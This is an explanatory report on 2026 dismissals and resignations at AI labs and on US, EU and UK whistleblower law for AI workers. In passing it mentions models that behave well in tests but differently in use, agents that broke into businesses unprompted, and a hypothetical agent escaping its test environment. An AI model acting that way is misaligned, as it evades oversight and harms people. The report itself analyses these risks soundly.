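| Wang's email access | She could open an executive's email | She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | What else, if anything, OpenAI holds against her |
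| The Astra article | OpenAI searched for a leaker | The three say they were not the source; Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters | Who the source was |
| Motive | The three had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI knew it | Korbak and Balesni say this was the cause; OpenAI denies it | How managers reached the decision |

OpenAI refers to established procedures, but according to the letter, the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. A dated copy of the rules would show who is right. In careful wording, it also describes Korbak as having "made every effort" to follow the policies and Balesni as having acted within the company's norms. Either could have done so and still broken a written rule. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, but OpenAI may have had a stricter idea of what was sensitive.

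Greenblatt's two roles make the Signal chats harder to judge. Korbak could properly discuss the attack logs with him as a METR contractor, but that would not entitle Korbak to discuss Astra's design. The three argue that they had no motive for the leak, because the article damaged their effort to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, although someone else with the same aims might have expected publicity to help.

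The letter also mentions rumours about a "shared board-level memo". The three say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, and the company has not said publicly whether such a memo played any part.

By the end of November, neither side seems to have gone to court, and no agency or board committee appears to have published findings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Their letter could not make the company produce its evidence.

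### How tribunals separate discipline from retaliation

Most employers in California can dismiss a worker without giving any reason, but they cannot do it for a reason that the law forbids. A court or labour agency hearing a retaliation claim therefore tries to find out why the company acted, and the company can win even if it acted harshly. Five things usually matter:

- *A protected act.* The worker must have done something the law protects, such as reporting a suspected crime to a regulator.
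- *Knowledge.* The person who made the decision must usually have known about the act, or have relied on someone who knew and wanted the worker gone.
- *Timing.* A dismissal a few days after a complaint suggests a link. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court thought that a gap of 20 months suggested there was none.
- *Unequal treatment.* It counts against the company if it kept other people who broke the same rule but had not complained.
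- *Pretext.* A stated reason looks false if the company keeps changing it, skips its own procedures or contradicts its own records. An employer that honestly but wrongly believed a worker was leaking has made a mistake, which is usually not retaliation.

The result can then depend on how large a part the protected act must have played in the dismissal. Under a "but-for" test, the worker must show that she would have kept her job if she had not spoken up. Under a "contributing factor" test, she only has to show that speaking up was one of the reasons, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

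In a hypothetical case, a tester reports an unsafe model to a regulator and, a week later, emails a design document to a friend at another lab. Her company dismisses her. The evidence shows that the report was part of the reason, but that there was a 60 per cent chance the company would have dismissed her for the email alone. Under the but-for test, she must show that she would more likely than not have kept her job without the report. The chance of that is only 40 per cent, so she loses. Under the contributing factor test, she only has to show that the report played a part. The company must then show that it was highly probable, say 75 per cent, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It can show only 60 per cent, so she wins.

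US federal law applies the but-for test to workers who complain of discrimination, following the Supreme Court's decision in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies the contributing factor test to staff of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that these workers do not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. California applies the contributing factor test in its general whistleblower law and its 2025 statute on frontier AI. The California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that workers suing under the general law do not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Evidence of pretext still helps, but a worker can win in California even if the employer's reason was genuine, as long as that reason was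 not enough on its own to lead to the dismissal.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

It is unclear whether any statute protects what Korbak, Balesni and Wang did. They mostly raised concerns inside the company and talked to outside researchers, and they have not said they reported a breach of the law to an authority. OpenAI's policy fits their conduct better, because it lists gaps in alignment, weak monitoring and emerging risks as proper subjects of concern and bans retaliation against staff who raise them. A company that breaks its own policy is not necessarily breaking the law, but a lawyer could use the breach as evidence that the stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext.

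OpenAI's knowledge of Balesni's concerns would be easy to prove, since he raised them with senior staff and a board member. All three had also been outspoken on social media, where Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent and Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. The timing of the dismissals does little to show whether they were retaliation or discipline. The three had been pressing their case for months, which fits retaliation, but OpenAI dismissed them about a week after it inspected their phones, which fits discipline.

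Evidence of unequal treatment could reveal much about why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Hundreds of Wang's colleagues signed the same petition, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed them for it, so signing alone was probably not the cause. A closer comparison is with the other people whom the security team interviewed. The researchers would have a much stronger case if some of those interviewees had used Signal for work but never campaigned on monitorability, and had kept their jobs, but only OpenAI has the records to show this.

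The best public evidence of pretext concerns Wang. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, but its spokeswoman said the access was not a problem. The company may object to something Wang read or did, but it has not said so. Its case against the other two seems stronger, because they used an unapproved channel and the messages no longer exist. Korbak answers that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Without the messages, the researchers can't show that the chats were harmless, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that they contained anything confidential. It could argue that using such a channel during a sensitive investigation was reason enough to dismiss them. Balesni has offered a more innocent explanation than retaliation. He wrote on X that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run inquiry by tired, paranoid people. If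 it was, OpenAI treated him unfairly but did not punish him for speaking up.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in early January after a period of leave. The stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called absolutely false. The case did not involve confidential information. She had opposed the company's plan to let adults create erotica with ChatGPT and had told colleagues that its protections for children were too weak. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

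A tribunal would probably easily find that OpenAI knew of her objections, because she had openly opposed a planned product. It would also want to know who complained about her and when, whether the inquiry began before she objected, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints, none of which is public. OpenAI's accusation was specific enough to investigate, but that does not make it true, and even a real complaint could have been an excuse to dismiss her.

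Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed anything sensitive and that seeking feedback this way was normal at the company. He had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and sent it to board members after a serious security incident. He says the company told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of just warning him.

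If OpenAI did tell him that, he had direct evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and probably enough to meet the but-for test as well. But the claim rests on his word alone, and a company spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. He would also have had to show that the law protected a memo about weak security that did not necessarily allege a crime.

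thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have stayed silent in 2026 because giving a specific reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 only made the company look worse. That is speculation, but companies have ordinary legal reasons to say little about people they have dismissed, so the silence is weak evidence that OpenAI has something to hide.

### Secrecy and fear

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. On 13 October, US federal agents arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing a court filing, that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet decided whether he is guilty. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices also said employees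 had complained for years about lax controls, and anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. A company with that history has to start enforcing its rules at some point, and the first people it disciplines will tend to feel singled out.

Keeping designs secret can also serve safety. If a technique makes models more capable but harder to monitor, publishing it helps competitors adopt it. Both Pachocki and the three researchers feared a race to adopt such techniques. Even Anthropic, which in the autumn agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, told its own employees to withhold model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

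These reasons apply far more strongly to trade secrets than to safety findings or facts about conduct. An outside evaluator needs staff to say which test results worry them and whether managers followed the company's own rules. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise concerns, and Wang worries that they will not tell auditors what is happening. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody seems to have surveyed the staff. OpenAI replies that spirited arguments about safety happen there every day. Both accounts could be true if employees still argue freely with each other but have become much more careful with outsiders.

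One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. However, the researchers say the access falls well short of what Altman promised.

Even justified dismissals can make employees afraid to talk to evaluators. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to avoid them all. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules could list the approved channels, the prohibited subjects and the people who can grant exceptions. They would place little burden on OpenAI and would probably protect its designs better than leaving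 employees to guess. The company could also let an independent lawyer examine the evidence against the three in confidence and publish only the conclusion. This would give its remaining staff some information about the dismissals without revealing how Astra works.

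## Press interviews, essays and open letters

Much of what outsiders know about the dismissals at OpenAI comes from an open letter, posts on X and newspaper interviews. Other people who leave AI companies explain very little. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI in the second week of February 2026, by which point half of the company's founders had gone. Tech Brew (2026) describes their farewell posts as amicable-sounding, but adds that Elon Musk made the departures sound like his own choice. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether either man objected to anything.

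A public statement can give a researcher's reason for leaving and also make a claim about the company that others can test. Besides Jacob Coxon, five researchers who left frontier developers in 2026 publicly gave their reasons. Their statements differed a lot in how much others could test.

### Five departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February, his last day. He blogs as mrinank and republished the letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He thanked his colleagues warmly and wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He asked Anthropic for nothing and said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

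Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. Her essay for The New York Times, which also appeared as DT Next's *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, was about the ads OpenAI had just begun testing in ChatGPT. She worries that ads based on what people have told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands, though she doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves. She proposed three alternatives: a surcharge on business customers to pay for free access, a board with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or a trust or cooperative that would control users' data. OpenAI said publicly that it would label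 the ads, put them below the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June and published his reasons in July. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes months of internal campaigning. He started in January, after federal agents had shot dead two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Under the 25-page proposal he sent to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a seven-member body would have reviewed contracts, and staff would have learned each year whether managers had overruled it. He says Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave a verdict. In April he found out from a Signal group that Google had signed with the Pentagon. A shorter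 essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Google answered that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but this did not satisfy Turner.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his central claim, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and now moves from launch to launch without enough care. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake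 can't cause a disaster. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also says it does not hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary, according to Ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on his website on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's faith in its own good intentions makes compromises on safety easier to justify, because keeping the company ahead of less responsible competitors seems like a good deed. He thinks this also gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors, since trusting them more would weaken its case for racing. He asks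 former colleagues to question these beliefs so that Anthropic can accept an industry agreement to slow down, even if it loses ground. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to this letter either.

### What an outsider could check

The table separates first-hand facts from forecasts and from criticisms of decisions that outsiders already knew about.

| Claim | Kind | Could an outsider check it? |
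|---|---|---|
| Sharma: staff face constant pressure to set their values aside | First-hand, but with no instance | Only with access to staff or internal documents |
| Hitzig: ads based on private conversations could manipulate users | Criticism of a known decision | Partly, by studying the ads and their effects |
| Hitzig: later ads will break OpenAI's rules | Forecast | Yes, in time, for labelling and placement |
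| Turner: senior staff never evaluated his proposal | First-hand fact | Only with Google's messages or the staff's own accounts |
| Turner: the Pentagon contract sets no binding limits | Criticism of a known decision | Only by reading the contract |
| Turner: Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025 | Criticism of a known decision | Yes, by comparing the published principles |
| Robinson: OpenAI takes too little care between launches | First-hand judgement | Partly, with internal launch records |
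| Robinson: models may behave well in tests and differently in use | Forecast | Partly, by testing whether models recognise a test |
| Robinson: AI agents could shut down hospitals like ransomware gangs | Forecast | Not before it happens |
| Zarkesh: Anthropic set a very high bar for decisions that risked falling behind | First-hand impression | Only through other staff |
| Zarkesh: Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own | Criticism of a known decision | Yes, by comparing versions of its policy |
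| Zarkesh: Anthropic has sped up the race | Criticism of a known strategy | Hardly, since nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic |
| Zarkesh: Anthropic may reject a useful slowdown agreement | Forecast | Yes, once there is an agreement to accept or reject |

The claims that are easiest to check mostly concern things outsiders already knew. For instance, IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026) confirms, independently of Turner, that Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI principles in February 2025. Outsiders could learn more from the first-hand claims, but checking them requires internal records or other witnesses.

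Insiders don't always have first-hand knowledge of the facts they rely on most. Hitzig writes that "it has been reported" that OpenAI optimises ChatGPT for daily active users, although she worked there for two years. A reader can't tell whether she never saw this herself or couldn't confirm it without revealing confidential information. Turner seems to know the contract's terms from press reports. Zarkesh describes Anthropic's early doubts about whether to do capabilities research, but he joined more than three years after the company was founded.

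In a footnote to his letter, Sharma names two internal documents in which he discussed the pressures in more detail. One is about planning for dangerous and uncertain futures, and the other is about making Anthropic more open and accountable to its own staff. He says he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevent it. For an investigator, this is the most useful part of the letter, because a board member or a regulator with the right powers could ask Anthropic for the documents by title. Readers mostly remember the letter for its poetry, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed the footnote.

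Hitzig's forecast about ads is easier to check than most because OpenAI published the rules she expects it to break. There are early signs of pressure on those rules. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote in January that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. The centre thinks this could lead to ads inside the chatbot's answers. But Hitzig gave no date, so five years of ads that followed every rule would not prove her wrong.

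Turner also infers that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, probably never threatened to resign over the Pentagon contract, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding term. The inference is weak, since Google might have refused even Dean. Dean later left, and in August Turner added a note that no public information linked the departure to the contract.

### What an interviewer adds

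Coxon's first post on X said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean that he had watched both companies cut corners. The next day he told Mills, in his interview with Axios, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. None of his seven posts contained this qualification. It doesn't contradict them, because he objects to the race itself, but it matters a great deal to an investigator because it means Coxon has no such incident at Anthropic to report.

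The interview also revealed that he still held equity in OpenAI, a possible conflict of interest. People who write their own statements can leave out such things because they don't think of them. An interviewer who knows the subject will usually ask about them.

A few critics suspected that advocacy groups had organised the resignation. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that three well-known advocates on AI risk, including Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center called it the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all." A false answer would carry no legal penalty because he was not under oath, but it would badly damage his credibility if emails later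 contradicted it. Fast reposts are weak evidence of a plan, since people who follow the subject tend to see such news early.

A good reporter also looks for corroboration. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, notes that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon. That supports his account of what people there fear, but not any particular claim about what the company did. Even the length of his time at Anthropic lacks a second source. Mills attributes the figure of four months to Coxon himself, while the commentator Jordan Schachtel claims, based on a photograph taken at a conference on 8 July, that he was there for less than two. Anthropic could settle this by confirming a date. Either figure is short of the six-month cliff, so the story about his shares doesn't depend on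 the answer.

The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, states that the contract puts no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. The entry is an AI-generated summary based on news coverage, so it repeats claims about the contract without corroborating them.

Reporters normally give the company a chance to respond before publication. The Associated Press asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Coxon for comment, and none of them answered immediately. Mills's article contains no comment from Anthropic, a weakness in an otherwise useful interview. According to Constantin, OpenAI's reply to Robinson listed improvements but did not dispute his description of how the company launches models. This slightly supports his account, though spokespeople avoid arguing about details for many reasons.

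Someone who wants to keep their job can show a document to a reporter, who can check it and publish its contents without naming the source. California courts generally cannot hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to identify a source, but Congress has never passed an equivalent law for federal courts. An employer can still look for traces that the source left at work, without the reporter's cooperation. After The Information published its article on Astra, OpenAI questioned its own staff and asked to see their phones. Readers also can't judge the motives of a person they can't identify.

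### Threads and self-written essays

Writers who publish their own statements avoid the mistakes journalists can introduce by shortening them. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or around 2030. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber changed this to within ten years in *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), and Townhall made nearly the same change. In *Gambling with our lives*, Fortune ran the Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026) under a headline about what Coxon had seen in three years "at the lab", although Coxon spent most of those years at OpenAI. Global News listed the industry's "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, among the crises Sharma feared, but his letter mentions it as a problem he was glad to have helped explain. In each case, readers could find the mistake because the original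 text was public.

A long essay can also give evidence that a news report has no room for. Turner gives dates and quotes his own internal messages, and he published a general version of his proposal, so lawyers can judge whether Google had a workable alternative. But on the Effective Altruism Forum, he warns readers of *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly".

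But nobody required him to include that warning, and a less careful writer could have left it out. He also criticises several people by name, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He says Russell's organisation promised its members a poll on the Pentagon's demands and then dropped it. The essay includes no statement from Russell, which a newspaper would normally have asked for.

The news site Transformer edited the shorter of Turner's two essays, and small changes there make it easier to see how much Turner knew and what Google did. In the long essay, he states that Google's contract restrictions were "even weaker than OpenAI's". In the shorter one, he says that the deal "reportedly" has fewer restrictions. He also mentions that junior staff reviewed his proposal before their seniors went silent, a detail that comes later in the long essay.

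### Criticism of the public route

Some critics think the press and social media select the most frightening claims. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that "fear sells", and that some of the most extreme views about the risk were the ones that reached the public. He doesn't accuse Coxon of planning this, and thinks Coxon happened to reach an audience that a summer of incidents had already made anxious. The criticism seems right about the thread, since far more people saw the posts than are likely to have read the qualification that Mills reported. It applies less well to essays. The New York Times published Hitzig's, though much of it was about cross-subsidies and German rules on worker representation.

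Critics of Sharma's letter had a different complaint, that it was too vague to be useful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked its footnotes and closing poem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* compared Sharma directly with Hitzig, praising Hitzig for warning of something "real and imminent". Readers can also supply their own meaning when a letter is vague. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) describes how people combined the letter with a separate Anthropic report on sabotage into a single story, though Sharma had accused nobody.

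Sharma's defence is that he was bound by confidentiality and had meant the letter as a goodbye to colleagues. Both points are fair, but confidentiality doesn't force anyone to be as vague as he was. Hitzig was specific without revealing any obvious secret because she argued about a decision that OpenAI had already announced. Sharma could have done the same with one of Anthropic's published policies. A researcher worried about something the company has never disclosed doesn't have this option, and may have to choose between a vague warning and silence.

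A third group of critics suspects that people resign publicly for attention or to please a cause. Michal Podlewski joked on X that the AI safety resignation letter is now "a distinct literary genre". PC Gamer wondered whether Sharma's stock had just vested. Nathan Halberstadt, also on X, linked Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI risk. Townhall gave some evidence for this link, reporting that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who supports strict AI regulation.

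These people's later actions don't fit the first suspicion very well. Sharma received invitations from podcasts and news programmes but announced a period of silence instead. Turner had refused to speak to the media during his internal campaign, even off the record. He was unemployed when he published his essay, having declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

The scholarship is a more interesting objection because it suggests that Coxon knew people who worried about AI long before he worked at a frontier developer. His fears may therefore owe less to what he saw there than readers assume. That would make his testimony less valuable as inside evidence, although it wouldn't make him insincere. He also spent the next few years building the models he had heard warnings about, which would be odd for a committed campaigner. Townhall adds that Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, which makes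 it harder to see why he would sponsor an attack on the company.

The most serious charge is that these statements spread alarm without evidence. The News International remarks that nobody can test a prediction of human extinction, such as the estimate of around 50 per cent that it attributes to Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher. Turner replied to NDTV that "there's smoke because there's smoke", and pointed to AI agents that had broken into real businesses without being told to. Those incidents are well documented. They show that companies can lose control of today's models, and they are a good reason to take Robinson's fear of ransomware-like agents seriously. Estimating the probability of human extinction from them would require a much longer argument.

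In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger concludes that the two never disagreed about the facts. That goes too far, since they could still differ over how likely disaster is and how far competitors can be trusted. Amodei's answer does make it difficult to dismiss Coxon's fears as the private alarm of one junior researcher, but it doesn't show that the fears are correct, because Amodei can't test the forecast either.

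### Why US law seldom rewards it

US whistleblower laws mostly reward people who take evidence of a legal violation to an agency that can enforce the law. The SEC, for example, pays eligible whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, but they must give the SEC the information. A newspaper can't impose a penalty, and the five researchers mostly described lawful conduct.

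Protection against dismissal can also depend on who receives the information. Boeing dismissed two auditors for talking to a Seattle newspaper about weak internal controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to supervisors, federal authorities and Congress, but not to the media. Under that decision, if an employee of a listed developer reported evidence of fraud on shareholders to the SEC and then talked to a journalist, the act would protect her only for the report to the SEC.

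## What the law protects

Whether the law protects someone who speaks out about an AI company usually depends on who they are, what they report, whom they tell, and what remedies they have if their employer retaliates. A problem with any one of these can be enough to defeat a claim. The two Boeing auditors, for example, lost because they went to a newspaper.

The table lists the answers to the four questions for the main laws that can apply to frontier developers and for a bill that Congress has not passed.

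| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Court orders, lawyers' fees |
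| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Staff, former staff, contractors, applicants, shareholders | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Shareholder fraud, some other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
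| Dodd-Frank | Anyone who reports to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, possibly an award |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Staff, former staff, some contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Supervisors, public agencies, courts, legislative committees | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
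| S.1792 (not enacted) | Staff, contractors, former staff and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. A safety team member qualifies, but a pretraining researcher who reads an alarming test result probably does not.

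The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who had foreseen it might not have met the threshold.

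She might still have been protected for reporting a breach of the act. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee can report that her company has broken its framework, however small the danger.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. Directors therefore cannot easily claim they never heard about a problem. But reports go only to the company, so the channel doesn't help much if the directors already know about the problem and have decided to go ahead.

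Other staff in California can use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees but only when they report a suspected breach of the law. Since January 2024, California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a report, though the employer can rebut this.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers far more people than SB 53, including former staff, trainees and people who learned of a breach while applying for a job. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

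The directive protects reports of breaches, including ones that are very likely to happen, but not reports of dangers that break no law. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious risks to public health and safety. A company that ignores such a risk is breaking the law, so an insider can often report the danger as a breach. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has its own channel for such reports.

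Unlike the American laws in the table, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. One of these conditions must hold:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and saw no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases).
- They have reasonable grounds to think that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
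- They have reasonable grounds to think that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

An engineer in Paris who learns that her company will release a dangerous model tomorrow without the required risk assessment could therefore tell a newspaper today. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same information to the AI Office, but European law is unlikely to protect her from being fired.

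Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that disclosure is in the public interest, even if nobody is breaking the law. It can also cover a disclosure to the press under stricter conditions, including that the worker does not act for personal gain and that going to the press is reasonable in the circumstances.

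### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers that takes effect in January 2027, does not seem to add whistleblower protections. Workers can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger whether or not the employer is breaking the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegality. Illinois is also an exception, since its general Whistleblower Act has covered such dangers since January 2025. These general statutes may be more useful than SB 53 to a pretraining researcher, because they apply regardless of her job title.

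### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would apply to almost any employer and protect three kinds of report.

A worker could report a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. This protection would have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo to OpenAI's board members about weak security did not necessarily allege a crime, but it would not have covered the document he shared with outside researchers.

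A worker could also report a breach of any federal law connected with the development or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In each case, a reasonable belief would be enough, so she would still be protected if she made an honest mistake.

The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and parkways less safe, and she eventually won her legal challenge. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and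 how bad it would be. A danger that arises only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This overstates the burden a little, because the whistleblower would only need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate.

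More seriously, the wording could leave an employee's first warning unprotected. Suppose a tester discovers that AI agents can get out of a test environment and onto the internet. She warns her manager, who fires her that afternoon. The company had not yet failed to respond to anything when she gave the warning, so on a literal reading her report is unprotected unless the danger also involves a security lapse or a breach of federal law. Yet this is the kind of report companies most want staff to make. A court might avoid such an odd result, but deleting the phrase about failing to respond would be safer.

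A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says she would have six years to bring a claim, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. The complaint to the department would follow the procedure of an existing airline whistleblower law, which allows 90 days, so a worker who waited a year might well lose her claim.

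The employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force her into arbitration. The bill also forbids discrimination in the conditions of "post-employment", which could arguably stop a company from excluding a former employee from a tender offer because she had spoken to Congress.

Gitau and colleagues identify several further gaps:

- Outside evaluators often test models under unpaid partnerships, so the developer is not their employer and the bill would not stop it from punishing them.
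- A worker who reports a breach of SB 53 or another state law would have no federal protection unless the report also fitted another part of the bill.
- The bill does not mention immigration status, although many AI researchers need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country.
- It lacks an equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, so a company could still use a broadly worded contract to scare people out of reporting.
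- The company would pay the worker but face no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

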